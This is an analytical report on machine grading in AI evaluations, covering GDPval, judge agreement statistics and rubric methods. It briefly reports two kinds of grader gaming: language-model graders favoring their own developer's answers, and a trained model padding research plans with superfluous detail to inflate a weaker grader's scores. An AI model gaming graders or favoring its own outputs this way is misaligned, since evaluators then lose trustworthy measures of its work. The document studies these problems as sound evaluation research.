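England's examination regulator has suggested that AI could check human markers by flagging large differences between their marks. OpenAI built a GPT-5-based grader for GDPval that compares two deliverables as an expert would. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the grader's agreement beyond chance was about three-quarters of a second expert's.

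GDPval still recommends human experts for grading. Its automated grader has no internet access, can run programs only in Python, and could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks.

A machine with this level of agreement could still be useful as a second reader. If errors are independent, as assumed earlier, one expert is right about 82% of the time and the machine, based on its agreement rate, about 74%. If the machine checks each expert's verdict and another expert settles any disagreement, the final verdict is right about 89% of the time.

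| Method | Expert gradings per comparison | Final verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 1.00 | 82% |
| One expert and the machine, with another expert if they disagree | 1.34 | 89% |
| Two experts, with a third if they disagree | 2.29 | 92% |

The machine would provide most of the benefit of a second expert for far less expert time. But nobody has shown that GDPval's grader works this well in practice, and the calculation overstates the benefit if the machine and the experts make the same mistakes.

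### Shared and self-favoring errors

A machine grader can agree with experts almost as often as experts agree with each other and still give a badly biased result. Suppose experts prefer an AI deliverable in 40 of 100 comparisons, and two machine graders each disagree with the experts 34 times. The first errs equally in both directions, so it also prefers the AI deliverable 40 times. The second errs only in favor of the AI, so it prefers the AI deliverable 74 times.

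| | Balanced errors | Self-favoring errors |
|---|---|---|
| Experts prefer the human, machine prefers the AI | 17 | 34 |
| Experts prefer the AI, machine prefers the human | 17 | 0 |
| Agreement with experts | 66% | 66% |
| AI win rate according to the machine | 40% | 74% |

Both machines have the same level of agreement, but the second nearly doubles the AI's win rate. GDPval's automated grader came closest to matching the agreement between experts when it judged models from companies other than OpenAI. It did worse on capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with earlier evidence that language models favor their own answers. Reporting how often the grader erred in each direction would show how much its errors affect win rates.

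*JHealthBench-L* reports whether machine graders score too high or too low on average. When a grader and a model come from the same developer, it also reports the model's rank under a second grader. Neither check can detect a bias that the human experts share with the machine graders. If both reward confident writing, that shared preference may raise their agreement.

Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans, using scores from a frozen copy of its original version, which checked each plan against a rubric. These scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps a stronger grader from another company, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer found the same improvement. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. The second grader's results helped the researchers avoid this problem, and they used the version from step 100.

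### Agreement between model judges

Goel and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether plans from many models satisfied each rubric item. Kappa between pairs of these judges ranged from 0.37 to 0.42, about the same as between experts on GDPval. Like human graders, the judges agreed more on concrete questions. Kappa was highest, at 0.57 to 0.63, on whether a plan covered everything an item asked for, and below 0.35 on whether the plan gave good reasons for its choices.

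The model judges agreed much less with the human experts. Kappa between each judge and the experts' majority verdict on a rubric item was only about 0.10 to 0.25, mainly because the judges were stricter. They agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' "unsatisfied" verdicts but only 22% to 49% of the "satisfied" ones. The experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it at all.

The published rates imply that experts judged about 84% of the items in the trained model's plans satisfied, while Claude accepted only about 29%. With rates that far apart, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.15 even if experts had approved every item that Claude approved, and the actual value was 0.13. Claude and the experts may therefore have had similar views of which items a plan handled best but applied very different pass marks.

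Combining the judges did not clearly help, either. GPT-5 alone reached a kappa of 0.44 with the experts' majority on which of two plans was better overall, while the majority vote of all three judges reached 0.30. The margin of error is about 0.2 for both figures, so the difference may be chance. Adding graders works best when each one contributes information, and a weak judge can add mostly noise. Claude's verdicts had almost no relation to the experts', with a kappa of 0.08, so including its vote could have made the combined verdict worse.

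### Five ways to use a rubric with a machine

Dev and colleagues compared five ways of having a language model apply a rubric. The simplest gives the model the whole rubric and asks for one score. The second has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first. The third checks a list of required items one by one, and the fourth breaks a general rubric into weighted criteria. The fifth uses software called DSPy to revise the instructions automatically.

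They tested these methods on student essays, responses to harmful requests, biology answers and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's scores were from the human experts' scores on average, as a share of the scoring scale.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
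| Item by item | – | – | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Weighted criteria | 13.6% | 23.5% | – | – |
| Automatic revision | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

Giving GPT-4.1 the whole rubric worked best or nearly best on every task. Smaller models sometimes did better with a list of items. On the biology answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it checked items one by one. This fits the explanation that smaller models have trouble applying many criteria at once.

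The study's main claim, that the whole-rubric method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, warrants more caution. The baseline graders also used the whole rubric but ran on weaker models, so the reduction shows the advantage of a better model. The whole-rubric method also had an advantage over the others on essays and biology, because the human experts had used the same rubrics to set the reference scores. The study tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so the five methods may work differently with newer graders.

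A low average error does not prove that a machine can tell good work from bad. Four models had the same 18.8% error on the DNA orders when they used automatically revised instructions, and each may have given every attempt the same score. Comparing each method's error with the error from giving every item one fixed score would show whether the machine's scores reflect differences in the quality of the work. Casabianca and colleagues made a similar comparison for automated essay scoring.

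These results are compatible with the consultation study, where case-specific criteria were often more reproducible. That study tested how consistently people ranked consultations, while the RAND study tested how closely machines matched experts' scores. Splitting a rubric into smaller questions can help people notice the same things without helping a machine reach the experts' overall score.

### What AI evaluations have adopted and tested

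| Remedy | Use in AI grading | Evidence that it works there |
|---|---|---|
| More independent graders | Usually two or three per item | Strong in theory, with larger gains if errors are independent |
| Written criteria | HealthBench and its adaptations; Shah and colleagues | More reproducible for communication, less clearly for diagnosis and treatment |
| Training and tests | GDPval's recruited experts; Shah and colleagues | Effect not measured |
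| Adjudication | *JHealthBench-L*; the clinical reasoning benchmark | Produces one label, but no evidence that the label is more accurate |
| Severity correction | Pairwise comparison in GDPval; repeated scoring by the same residents | Removes severity by design, but the gain is not measured |
| Duplicate grading of a sample | *LiveMedBench*; ten repeated scenarios in the consultation study | Measures noise without reducing it |
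| Machine graders | GDPval; Goel and colleagues; Dev and colleagues | Sometimes close to human agreement, but untested as a check on experts |
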